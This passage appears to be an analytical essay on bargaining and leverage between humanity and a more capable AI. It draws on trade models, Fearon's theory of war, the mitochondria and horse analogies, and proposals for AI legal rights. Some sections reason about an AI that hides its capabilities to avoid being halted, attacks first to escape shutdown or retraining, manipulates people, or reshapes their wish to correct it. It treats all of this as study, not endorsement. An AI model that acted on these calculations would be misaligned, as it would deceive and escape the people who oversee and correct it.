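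An AI could also leave people their land and take their labour. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that Ricardo's theory requires trading partners to own themselves, so that they can refuse a deal and support themselves instead. It imagines an England whose dictator conquers Portugal and orders everyone there to make wine or cloth. Comparative advantage would still determine who made what, because the dictator would want each country to do the work it was relatively best at. But whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on what the dictator wanted for them, since their alternative to obeying would be death rather than self-sufficiency. Horses were in this position long before cars and tractors arrived, because they never agreed to work for their keep and couldn't leave.

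### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a far more capable AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, carrying glue into cracks, chasing pests off crops and spying. People couldn't get this work by force, because killing a colony would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs. Grace therefore considers the usual explanation for the lack of trade mostly wrong, namely that ants are too weak to have anything worth buying and that people could simply take anything they did have.

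Ants would also clean floors at a reasonable price. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and supposes that they would work for $5. A colony of meat ants can strip roughly 70 grams a day from a carcass, which is probably more than the crumbs dropped in a small cafeteria. Human cleaners cost about $35 an hour. These are very rough guesses, but they would have to be badly wrong for the ants to be a bad deal, even though people are already fairly good at cleaning floors.

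According to Grace, people can't make deals with ants because ants can't understand them. We can't tell ants what we want or what we would give them in return. They may also lack the necessary concepts, or the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even very simple communication would help both sides, for example if a colony could grasp that it would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen. Grace thinks the comparison with ants is misleading because an AI can talk to people. A superhuman AI would presumably have many thoughts that people couldn't follow, but people wouldn't need to understand those thoughts to make most deals with it.

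A stronger agent that can talk to a weaker one may threaten it instead of offering a fair trade. Grace's other message for the ants is that we won't kill them if they go somewhere else. This would save everyone trouble, but it is coercion rather than trade.

Grace also concedes a more serious problem, which is that AI may eventually be able to do everything people can, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. She suggests that AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with us, since it would probably be better than us at working out how to communicate with them.

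An AI could be strong enough to take control while still relying on people for various odd jobs, just as people would still find uses for ants. But a few odd jobs might not be worth the land, food and energy that people need.

### How useful people would have to be

Mohseni's model makes this comparison exact. In it, humanity and AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest, 1 − x.

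Humans' wellbeing is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Wellbeing rises with x, but by less with each extra bit of resources. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their wellbeing was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Mohseni calls this their no-interaction baseline, meaning how well off they would be if the AI didn't exist. AI makes people more productive, so they can reach 0.63 with a smaller share, x_h, which equals 1/s in this model. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before.

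The AI's capability, κ, is how much it produces toward its own goal from one unit of resources. It produces at this full rate only if humans get at least a share x̄, the minimum needed to keep human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its output falls to a fraction θ of the full rate, which is the part it can produce without any human contribution. This fraction is the AI's independence, and it ranges from 0, where the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, where it doesn't need them.

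If we assume the AI gives no weight to human interests, we can work out when a deal could leave both sides better off than they would be without each other.

1. Without humans, the AI keeps all the resources and produces κθ.
2. If it gives humans a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). This is more than κθ only if x is below 1 − θ.
3. It would never choose to give them a share smaller than x̄, because it would lose those resources and get no help in return.
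4. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h.
5. So a suitable share exists only if 1 − θ is larger than both x̄ and x_h. Put another way, θ must be below 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

For example, let s = 10, so x_h = 0.1, and let x̄ = 0.05. The larger of x_h and x̄ is 0.1, so trade can keep humans above their baseline only while θ is below 0.9. The table shows the most the AI could give up without the deal leaving it worse off.

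| AI's independence (θ) | Upper limit on the human share | Human wellbeing at that limit (0.63 before AI) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the row for 0.92, the AI still gains from human help and would give up anything from 5% to just under 8% of the resources to get it. People could all have jobs and still be worse off than before AI existed. Comparative advantage implies only that people add something, so that θ is below 1. For people to do well, what they add has to be worth more than the share of resources they need. In Armstrong's example, the human saves the AI 10 joules per video but uses 10,000.

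### Why capability drops out

The AI's capability, κ, cancels out of the final condition because it multiplies both what the AI produces with human help and what it produces alone. Suppose θ is 0.6 and humans get a fifth of the resources. An AI with κ = 1 produces 0.8 with human help and 0.6 alone, while an AI with κ = 1,000 produces 800 and 600. Both lose a quarter of their output if the humans leave, so the more capable AI has just as much reason to keep them.

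An AI could therefore outperform every human mathematician and still have a θ close to zero, because it would need people to build its chips and repair its power lines. It would still have to pay them well. For this reason, Mohseni recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still depends on humans, as well as how capable AI is.

Mohseni's result compares AIs that differ in capability but need people equally, so it doesn't conflict with Armstrong's example, in which a more efficient AI had more reason to steal. As Armstrong's AI gets better at making videos, the human's videos save it less energy, so it needs the human less.

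In practice, the two would probably rise together, though Mohseni assumes this rather than deriving it. Dependence would end if AI could do all the work humans do and robots could handle the whole supply chain for computing. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, as they often have after earlier automation, and then θ might never reach 1.

Greater AI capability could also help people by making them more productive. If s rose from 10 to 100, they would need only 1% of the resources to match their old standard of living. The 5% needed to sustain human labour would then be the larger requirement, so trade could work until θ reached 0.95. Better technology can postpone the point at which trade stops being a good deal, but it can't help at θ = 1, where an AI without regard for people loses output on everything it leaves them.

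### Getting less than the help is worth

The condition shows only whether a deal that benefits both sides is possible. The AI might still insist on one that leaves people below their no-interaction baseline. They might accept it because their disagreement point, which is how well off they would be if bargaining failed, can be even lower. For example, suppose a villager grazes sheep on common land until a company buys the land and offers him a job. If he turns the job down, he doesn't get the pasture back. He may accept wages that leave him poorer than he was before the company came, because having neither the job nor the pasture would be worse.

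Something similar could happen to humanity if AI outbid people for land and energy. Mohseni predicts the deal with a standard formula from bargaining theory, which picks the share that maximises

(u_H − d_H)^(1−p) × (u_A − d_A)^p.

Here u_H and u_A are how well humans and the AI do under the deal, and d_H and d_A are their disagreement points. The AI's bargaining power, p, lies between 0 and 1 and includes advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position. The formula includes the humans' disagreement point but not their old standard of living, so it does not protect that standard.

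Suppose that failed talks would halve people's pre-AI wellbeing, from 0.63 to about 0.32. As p approaches 1, the AI gives them as little as it can while keeping them at work. With the earlier numbers, this is 5% of the resources, which gives them a wellbeing of 0.39. They accept because they would be worse off if talks failed, even though they were better off before AI. This can happen even at θ = 0, when the AI can't produce anything without them. Similarly, factories have often paid workers barely enough to live on, even when they couldn't run for a day without them.

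The effect can be large in one possible future that Mohseni traces, where the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all grow, along with the harm to humans if talks fail. In this example, people need a third of the resources, so a deal that meets this need remains possible until θ is about 0.67. But they fall below their baseline when θ is only about 0.34, while the AI still relies on them for around two thirds of its full output.

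Mohseni also ran the model with 16,384 combinations of settings. A deal that would benefit both sides was possible in 62% of them, but trade left both sides better off in only 37%. The gap comes from the AI's bargaining power. The percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose for the settings, so they don't measure how likely either outcome is in reality.

An AI's dependence on people also gives them little bargaining power if they compete to supply the same thing. Suppose an AI needs technicians, and either of two identical towns can provide all of them. If one town asks for a wellbeing of 0.6, the other can win the contract by asking for 0.5, and the first can reply with 0.4. This continues until both ask for no more than they would get if talks failed. It happens however badly the AI needs technicians, because it doesn't need either town in particular. The towns could avoid this by bargaining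 together, as workers in a trade union do.

The benefits of dependence could therefore go to a small group. Mohseni considers a case where 5% of people control something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of advanced chips. That group stays above baseline without any goodwill from the AI until θ is about 0.92. Everyone else is already below baseline at θ = 0.5 unless the AI has considerable regard for them. Mohseni attributes this gap to the assumptions that most people have less bargaining power than the group and would lose more if talks failed. Both assumptions seem plausible for people who are easy to replace.

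Competition between AIs can also work in humans' favour. If several AIs want help that humans can give to only one of them, they will bid up the price. But none will bid above 1 − θ, the point at which it would do just as well without people. Rival bidders therefore get people the full value of their help, but this is very little once the AIs barely need it. AIs that are copies of one model, or that one company runs, might not bid against each other at all.

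### Mitochondria

Very unequal partnerships sometimes last. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in animal and plant cells, descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. They are still there, although their hosts are far larger and more complex.

Mohseni thinks mitochondria have lasted because their host cells still need them and control them. Karnkowska and Hampl (2016), in *The curious case of vanishing mitochondria*, report that between 1,000 and 3,000 genes disappeared or moved to the host's nucleus as a bacterium evolved into the mitochondrion. *Mitochondria at the extremes* describes this as a surrender of "executive control". If humans lasted alongside AI on similar terms, AI might decide how many humans there were and how they lived.

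The best evidence that need matters comes from *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lives in animals' guts, where there is little oxygen. Many organisms in low-oxygen environments no longer use mitochondria for energy but keep shrunken versions for other essential jobs, usually assembling the iron-sulphur clusters that every cell needs. The ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* picked up bacterial genes that do this job elsewhere in the cell, and its mitochondria have vanished completely, which means that θ reached 1 in Mohseni's terms.

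But such losses are extremely rare. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* describes *Monocercomonoides* as the only organism conclusively shown to have lost its mitochondria. Even one small task seems enough to preserve them. The parasite that causes amoebic dysentery has mitochondria that don't produce energy and probably don't assemble iron-sulphur clusters either. Karnkowska and Hampl suggest that the parasite keeps them because they make compounds it needs to form cysts.

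This offers slight reason to hope that humans could remain useful to AI, at least in small ways. However, the microbe *Monocercomonoides* acquired its replacement for mitochondria by chance, while an AI could deliberately look for a replacement for humans.

Lasting dependence also needn't benefit either partner. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled pairs of species that can't survive apart, one of which lives inside the other. They point out that one or both partners may do no better than before they met, or even worse. Mohseni makes the same comparison for humans and AI. In their models, the smaller partner usually ends up exploiting its host, especially when many symbionts share a cell or can move between hosts. This supports Mohseni's distinction between needing a partner and gaining from it, but it counts against any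 general rule that the stronger partner benefits more.

### Horses after the tractor

American farm horses are a closer match, because their owners could plan and could compare them with a new machine, the tractor. Horses were also expensive to feed. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) estimates that farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22% of US cropland between 1880 and 1920, and that those in cities and mines ate another 5%. Tractors freed that land to grow food that farmers could sell. The number of horses and mules fell from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). Over the same period, the cropland that fed them shrank from 93 million acres to 5 million.

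This is roughly what Mohseni's model would predict. Horses received a large share of the land while farmers needed them and lost nearly all of it once farmers didn't. Horses also had no bargaining power, and one could easily replace another.

The change took decades, however, and it happened one task at a time. Early tractors could plow but couldn't work among growing crops. A tractor that could do so appeared in 1924, and rubber tyres in the 1930s made tractors better at hauling. In 1940, about four fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules. Mohseni's model, in which human help is either fully present or absent, leaves out this period of partial replacement.

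Horses also became cheaper as tractors spread, with their inflation-adjusted price falling by more than half between 1915 and 1925. The price of feed eventually dropped too, partly because farmers needed less of it. These lower prices kept horses competitive with tractors for longer. Human workers might likewise keep their jobs for a while as AI improves, but at lower and lower pay.

Horse numbers fell mainly because farmers bred fewer horses, not because of slaughter, although people who use horses as a warning about AI often mention glue factories. Olmstead and Rhode found that when the price of a grown horse fell permanently by 10% relative to the cost of raising one, the ratio of colts to all horses and mules fell by about 7% to 9%. In 1940, only about 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. That share rose later but never reached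 half. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor, in part because they were fond of them.

Breeders could do this because they decided how many foals there would be. People decide for themselves how many children to have, and they can own land, vote and go on strike. The comparison therefore applies best to a future in which an AI has taken those powers away.

The number of horses has since partly recovered. Kilby cites an industry survey that put it at 9.2 million in 2003, about a third of the old peak for horses and mules together. Hardly any of these horses pull plows. People keep most of them for company and the pleasure of riding.

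## When the weaker side can still impose costs

Unlike farm horses replaced by tractors, people might be able to resist an AI that no longer needed their work. They might cut its power lines or destroy its data centres. This ability to make the stronger side lose something is the second kind of leverage. Even an AI that was sure to win a fight would suffer losses, and these might be large enough to make it leave people alone or offer them something in return for not fighting.

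### Why there is usually a deal that beats fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who understand the damage wars do still fight them. War is destructive, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to the same outcome without fighting.

In Fearon's model, applied to an AI and humanity, both sides want one unit of resources, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI would win with probability p. A war would cost the AI c_A and humans c_B, in the same units as the resources.

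1. By fighting, the AI can expect p − c_A. It prefers any deal that gives it more than this.
2. Humans can expect 1 − p − c_B. They prefer any deal that leaves the AI with less than p + c_B.
3. So both sides prefer any AI share between p − c_A and p + c_B to a war.

If the AI would win with probability 0.8 and a war would cost each side 0.1, the AI can expect 0.7 from fighting and humans can expect 0.1. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.7 and 0.9 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width equals the total cost of the war, which a deal avoids.

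The result needs three assumptions. There must be a true probability that the AI would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side can enjoy gambling so much that it would rather risk everything than take a fair share. And it must be possible to divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thinks the last assumption usually holds, since the parties can add money to a deal or take turns. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts.

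### Peace on worse terms

Now suppose the AI would win with probability 0.99 and a war would cost it only 0.001. It can expect 0.989 from fighting, so it won't accept a deal that leaves humans more than 1.1% of the resources. If a war would still cost humans 0.1, they can expect −0.09 from fighting, which is worse than handing over everything. A deal can still leave both sides better off than war, but humans get almost nothing from it.

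| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to the AI | Cost of war to humans | Human shares that beat war for both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% to 30% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.1 | up to 11% |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.1 | up to 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.1 | up to 51% |

In the last row, an AI that is almost certain to win could still let humans keep half. This is possible because Fearon measures the cost of a war relative to what the winner would gain from it. If two countries have little to gain by defeating each other, the cost of even a small war is high relative to that gain. An AI that had hardly any use for human land or energy could be in the same position.

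A growing capability advantage therefore doesn't make war inevitable in this model. It raises the AI's chance of winning and probably lowers its costs, and both changes reduce what humans can demand in a settlement. If humans and a much more capable AI were not at war, we could infer very little from that about how well humans were doing.

### When the two sides disagree about who would win

The bargaining range can disappear if both sides are optimistic. Suppose the AI thinks it would win with probability 0.8, while humans think their own chance is 0.5. With costs of 0.1 each, the AI insists on at least 0.7 and humans insist on at least 0.4. These add up to 1.1, so no deal satisfies both.

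The two sides could compare what they know about their strength, but each gets a better deal if the other overestimates it, so neither has much reason to believe the other. A side can also lose an advantage by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders knew much more about both armies than Russia's did. As Fearon explains, the Russians wouldn't have believed Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's troops, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might have stopped working. An AI that had found a way to shut down a country's power grid would have the same problem, because demonstrating the flaw would let engineers repair it.

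The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that disagreements like this are unusually likely between humans and AI. Countries that go to war have often fought each other before, with weapons both understand. Humans and AI have no such history, and they might fight mostly through computer networks, where there is little experience to go on. AI developers test their models on benchmarks, but no one knows how to use the scores to estimate the chance of winning a war. AI systems also tend to behave unpredictably in situations unlike the ones they were trained on.

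Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, since two sides could be equally uncertain and still agree on the odds. Goldstein accepts this but expects humans and AIs to disagree about them for two further reasons. An AI may draw different conclusions from the same evidence because it reasons differently. And many people doubt that an AI could be an agent with plans, so they may put their chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate. The second reason seems to me stronger than the first only where leaders ignore evidence. Better tests of AI capability would help reduce both sources of disagreement.

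 Goldstein's own remedies include better measurement and practice war games that involve AI systems.

Goldstein limits his argument to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a much weaker AI would pose little risk and a much stronger one would have no reason to bargain. The stronger side has less to lose from a conflict as the gap in power grows, which is why people don't bargain with the ants whose hills they step on. A conflict between sides closer in power could still be very bloody. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has remarked that a weaker AI may need to kill more people to take power.

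### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Two sides that agree on the odds of winning a war can still go to war if those odds are about to change. Suppose humans and an AI have one unit of resources to divide this year and another next year. The AI would win a war with probability 0.3 this year but 0.9 next year. Each side would lose 0.1 units by fighting, and the winner of a war this year would take both years' resources.

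1. If humans fight now, they can expect 70% of two units, minus 0.1, which is 1.3.
2. If they wait, they will be weak next year. They could then expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from fighting, so the AI could demand everything.
3. The most the AI can offer this year is the whole unit. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 to humans.
4. Since 1.3 is more than 1, humans do better to attack now.

Both sides would prefer to split the resources 70 to 30 in both years. Humans would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it could expect from a war. The AI would promise this today, but next year it would do better to break the promise, and humans know that. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. It arises because the AI's chance of winning changes, even if its intentions stay the same.

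Whether peace is possible depends on the size of the shift in power. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.5 next year, humans could expect 0.4 from a war then, so the AI would have to leave them at least that much. Giving them everything this year could raise their total to 1.4 and make waiting worthwhile. With these numbers, peace is possible as long as the AI's chance next year stays below 0.6. More generally, Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down.

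Goldstein expects AI to cause shifts of this kind. Adding computing power and data improves models fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly. AIs may also speed up their own development. METR has found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months, though performance on these tasks is a poor guide to who would win a war. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would give the two sides more time to adjust their deals.

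Some deals would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and humans could use the switch to extract further concessions, while giving up the switch would weaken humans. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the territory has an advantage in the next fight. A compromise over an AI's right to improve itself has the same problem, because even a limited right makes the AI somewhat stronger.

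An advantage to attacking first can also rule out peace. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose an AI would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first but 0.6 if humans did, and each side loses 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. No peaceful split would then satisfy both sides, because the AI would accept no less than 0.8 and humans would let it have no more than 0.7. Fearon doubts that the advantage is often this large between countries. Even the leaders of 1914, who believed strongly in attacking first, had previously lived in peace with the same weapons. The advantage might be larger between a company and an AI, because the company might be able to switch the AI off without warning, and the AI might be safe from this only if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

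Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Countries sometimes spare each other's cities and civilians because each has its own to protect. An AI might have neither, and its data centres might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so the two sides would have a border to respect. The proposal is speculative, and it would also give the AIs a base.

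### Halting AI before it gets stronger

If people feared a future AI, they could stop developing it instead of going to war. Mohseni models this choice in two periods. In the first, humans and an AI have a deal. Humans can then halt the AI's development, which keeps the deal in place, or they can let the AI become more capable and independent and bargain with it again in the second period. They halt development if they expect the later deal to be worse for them than the current one.

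For example, suppose humans get 16% of the resources under the present deal. With the formula and productivity (s = 10) from the earlier examples, their wellbeing is about 0.8. If they let development continue, the AI will produce ten times as much from each unit of resources. It could then give humans 23%, which would raise their wellbeing to 0.9, and still have about nine times its present output. But by then it won't need them, and it could offer them far less. So humans halt development, and both sides miss out on a better deal.

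Mohseni shows that this kind of waste disappears if the AI can bind itself in advance to a later share. Humans would then halt only when no later deal could have made one side better off without making the other worse off. He also shows that if humans would halt at one level of the AI's independence, its bargaining power, or the harm they would suffer if talks failed, they would halt at any higher level at which a deal was still possible.

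An AI's moderate regard for humans can make halting more common rather than less. In one of Mohseni's examples, it improved the deal people already had, so they had more to lose by continuing. Needless halts disappeared only when the AI's regard for humans was very high.

It is hard to bind an AI to a promise if it may later be able to outthink whoever enforces it. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers how AIs with broadly human abilities might make promises to one another. One AI could let another inspect a copy of itself, or they could jointly build a new AI whose goal was to carry out their treaty. But Clifton warns that AIs might become able to start a destructive war well before they can do either. People inspecting a copy would also need to understand it. And an AI that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, which could make some conflicts worse.

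Mohseni recommends building such arrangements while humans can still halt AI development, because the terms will reflect which side has the stronger position when the two agree on them.

Humans also need to know when to halt an AI, and the AI may not want them to know. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If continuing is worth 10 to an AI and tests catch 70% of those that hide their abilities, hiding gives it a 30% chance of continuing, which is worth 3 on average. In Mohseni's model, every highly capable AI hides its abilities if doing so reduces its payoff by less than 3, as long as such AIs are rare enough that humans don't halt all of them anyway. This includes AIs with high regard for humans, because they want to continue too. An AI that hides its abilities therefore isn't necessarily misaligned in this model, because a rule that halts AIs purely for being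 capable gives every capable AI a reason to hide.

### How much damage would be enough

Suppose the AI eventually becomes fully independent, so that θ is 1 and people have no useful work to offer it. In Mohseni's model, people can still be as well off as they were before AI, provided they can do the AI enough damage. He defines γ as the fraction of its full output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed.

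1. If the AI gives humans a share x, it keeps 1 − x of its full output.
2. If bargaining fails, it keeps 1 − γ.
3. So an AI with no regard for humans prefers a deal only if x is less than γ.
4. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is more than x_h, the share that would restore their old standard of living.
5. A deal that meets both conditions exists only if x_h is less than γ.

This matches Fearon's model for an AI that is certain to win, where humans can get at most the AI's cost of fighting.

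Suppose humans need 10% of the resources and can destroy 1,000 units of the AI's output. If its full output is 5,000, γ is 0.2. The AI would give up any share below 20% to avoid a conflict, so a deal can protect humans' old standard of living. If its output grows to 50,000, the same damage makes γ only 0.02. The AI would then give up at most 2%, leaving humans with a wellbeing of about 0.18, compared with 0.63 before AI. The protection ends when the AI's output reaches 10,000.

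Capability cancelled out when people's only leverage was their usefulness, but it doesn't here, because the damage people can do is a fixed amount. They could keep their leverage if the damage grew with the AI's output. For example, if the AI relied on one network for everything and people could disable it for a fifth of the year, γ would stay at 0.2 however much the AI produced. But an AI that noticed this would have a strong reason to build a second network.

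Better technology could also help, as it did with trade. If it cut x_h to 1%, a γ of 0.02 would be enough again. Mohseni doubts that technology can keep lowering x_h indefinitely, since people will always need some land, food and energy.

The two kinds of leverage add up. If an AI can produce 95% of its output without people, their help is worth only 5% to it, which is less than the 10% they need. If they could also destroy 6% of its output, it would give up as much as 11% to keep their help and prevent the damage. As before, an AI with enough bargaining power might still give them less.

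Humans whose only leverage is the ability to do damage are less secure than humans who are useful to the AI. An AI would be better off without people who can only threaten it, so it has a reason to disarm them. A power station engineer who could sabotage the grid is safer if the AI also needs her to run it.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using the law to make peace more valuable. It argues that humans and misaligned AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked. Companies currently own their AIs and can legally delete or retrain them. A company has a reason to do this to an AI with the wrong goals, and an AI that expects to be deleted or retrained has a reason to attack first.

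Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with the following payoffs. An attack by humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans face the same payoffs, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

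Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while still letting companies make them work. If this right made obedience worth 1,500 to the AI, it would prefer obeying to the 1,000 it would get in a war, and humans would get 3,500. But this works only for some payoffs. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, leaving them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. Humans would also have to give up something every year to respect the right, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep doing so.

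They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as companies already can. A contract not to fight wouldn't work, because a successful attack would leave nobody to enforce it, but courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI might sell a cure for a cancer in return for computing time that it could use for its own goals. Each such deal benefits both sides, and over many years the gains could exceed anything either side could seize.

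Suppose future trade would be worth 2,500 to each side. Peace would then be worth 5,500, while attacking a peaceful partner would still bring in 5,000. Fearon points out that repeating the gunslingers' game doesn't help them by itself, because a dead loser can't retaliate. Trade gives each side a reason to keep the other alive. But if the rest of the table stays the same, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack, so each side would need some confidence that the other also valued the trade.

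Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of roughly human-level power, with a wide margin either way. They exclude the most capable AIs because one that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They still think comparative advantage could keep trade worthwhile long after AIs surpass people, perhaps even with some superintelligent ones. Mohseni disagrees, arguing that the gains from trade disappear as an AI becomes independent. In the example, peace stops being the better choice once future trade is worth less than 2,000. The law might still protect people after that, but only if whoever enforced it, possibly another AI, cared enough about them to do so.

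### Would an AI that no longer needed people bother to harm them?

Mohseni cites the AI researcher Matthew Barnett for the opposing view that an AI which doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Barnett first considers AIs about as capable as people. Even one that only wanted paperclips would be unwise to steal them, because people might catch it and switch it off. If it could own property, it would probably get more paperclips by earning money and buying them.

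Barnett compares humans living alongside much more capable AIs to hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever get in the way of anyone else's plans. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. As a group loses power, it becomes easier to harm, but others also have less to gain by harming it.

The first part of this argument depends on how likely the AI is to be caught. Suppose an AI could double its wealth through a crime, with a 40% chance that people would catch it and take everything. On average it would end up with 1.2 times its starting wealth, so an AI that cared only about its average wealth would do better to commit the crime. A more capable AI would probably be harder to catch. Most people obey the law partly because they care about doing what others consider right, and an AI might not share this motive.

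The second part is more persuasive about humans as obstacles than about humans as owners of things an AI wants. Hunter-gatherers have lost much land to people who had no quarrel with them. Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI would leave people no worse off if it could get everything it wants without taking anything from them, and that people who want only to consume may take few resources to satisfy. But people who want to be able to correct the AI would remain an obstacle to it.

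In Fearon's model, c_A is the AI's cost of fighting relative to what it would win. Mohseni expects this to fall, because the damage people can do will shrink compared with everything the AI can produce, but Barnett's argument implies that it could stay high, because the AI would have so little to gain. With a 99% chance of winning, the AI would give up at most 1.1% of the resources to avoid a fight in Mohseni's kind of case, where c_A is 0.001, but as much as 51% in Barnett's, where it is 0.5. Which case applies depends largely on how much the AI wants the land, energy and materials that people use.

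## When manipulation is cheaper than payment or force

An AI that wants a power station engineer to keep the electricity on could pay her, threaten her or trick her. Paying is expensive if she bargains well, and threatening her is risky if she can sabotage the station. Manipulation can avoid both problems. An engineer who doesn't realise that the AI is steering her won't use her leverage to hold out for better pay or fight back.

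### What manipulation needs

To manipulate someone, an agent needs some idea of how they will react and a way to influence them. The target must also have a choice that affects the outcome. For example, a con artist who phones a widow and pretends to work for her bank needs to know what would frighten her. He needs her phone number and enough of her trust to keep her talking. He also needs her to make the transfer. If he had her password, he could take the money without calling.

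A capability advantage should improve the manipulator's model of the target. An agent that predicts people better can compare several approaches in advance and pick the most promising one. The advantage should also improve the channel, because a very capable AI could find ways to reach someone who ignores it, perhaps through her sister or her boss. But the channel also depends on power, because people who control a network can cut an AI off from it, however persuasive it is.

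But an AI with a large enough advantage may no longer depend on the target's choices. The engineer's decisions stop mattering once robots can run the station without her, or once the AI controls the switch she would have used to cut the power. A growing advantage therefore makes manipulation easier but also gives the AI less reason to use it.

### When manipulation pays

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI wants people's cooperation and can get it by paying or manipulating them.

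| AI's advantage | Worth of cooperation | Cost of buying it | Cost of manipulation | Best choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 6 | 8 | Pay (gains 4) |
| Medium | 10 | 6 | 2 | Manipulate (gains 8) |
| Large | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | Neither |

An AI with a small capability advantage over humans isn't good enough at manipulation for it to be worthwhile. With a medium advantage, it is good at manipulation and still needs people, so manipulation is worthwhile. With a large advantage, it could manipulate people easily, but it would get back only half of what it put in.

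More generally, an AI with no scruples about manipulation will use it when

m < min(v, p, f),

where m is the cost of manipulation, v is what cooperation is worth, p is the price of buying it and f is the cost of getting it by force. If m and v change as they do in the table, AIs will manipulate people most at intermediate advantages.

Force can produce a similar peak in manipulation even when the stronger side still cares about the result. Parents negotiate with a teenager, distract a toddler with a toy, and pick up a baby. In the table's last row, an AI that could force people to cooperate at a cost of 0.2 would do so rather than leave them alone.

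Whether manipulation is the AI's better choice also depends on the risk of discovery. Suppose that manipulating the engineer takes 2 units of effort, with a 10% chance that she notices and the AI loses 50 units as a result. The expected loss, including the effort, is then 7 units, so the AI would do better to pay her 6. If greater capability cut the chance of discovery to 2%, the expected loss would fall to 3 and manipulation would be the better choice again.

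### When manipulation is almost free

The peak appears only if the value of cooperation falls faster than the cost of manipulation. If manipulation cost 0.01 at a large advantage instead of 1, the AI would gain 0.49 by manipulating someone whose help was worth only 0.5. Email similarly lowered the cost of fraud. Con artists had to choose their victims carefully when they visited them or wrote to them by hand. Now they can send millions of messages and profit if a handful of people reply.

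An AI might also change what people want, so that it doesn't have to steer each decision. If manipulating the engineer once takes 2 units of resources and permanently changing her preferences takes 12, changing them uses fewer resources if the AI expects to need her more than six times. The AI might have a reason to do this even if it no longer needed anyone's help. People who want to correct it would stop being an obstacle if they lost that desire. People might also settle for a tiny share of the world's resources if the AI first made them want very little.

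Humans could be perfectly satisfied if an AI chose the goals they were free to pursue, but that choice makes it doubtful whether the AI would be tolerating them.

### What makes AI persuasive

Experiments can show whether today's models become more persuasive as they become more capable, but not what a far more capable AI would do. Most of these experiments measure persuasion, which includes giving people good reasons, so they are only indirect evidence about manipulation.

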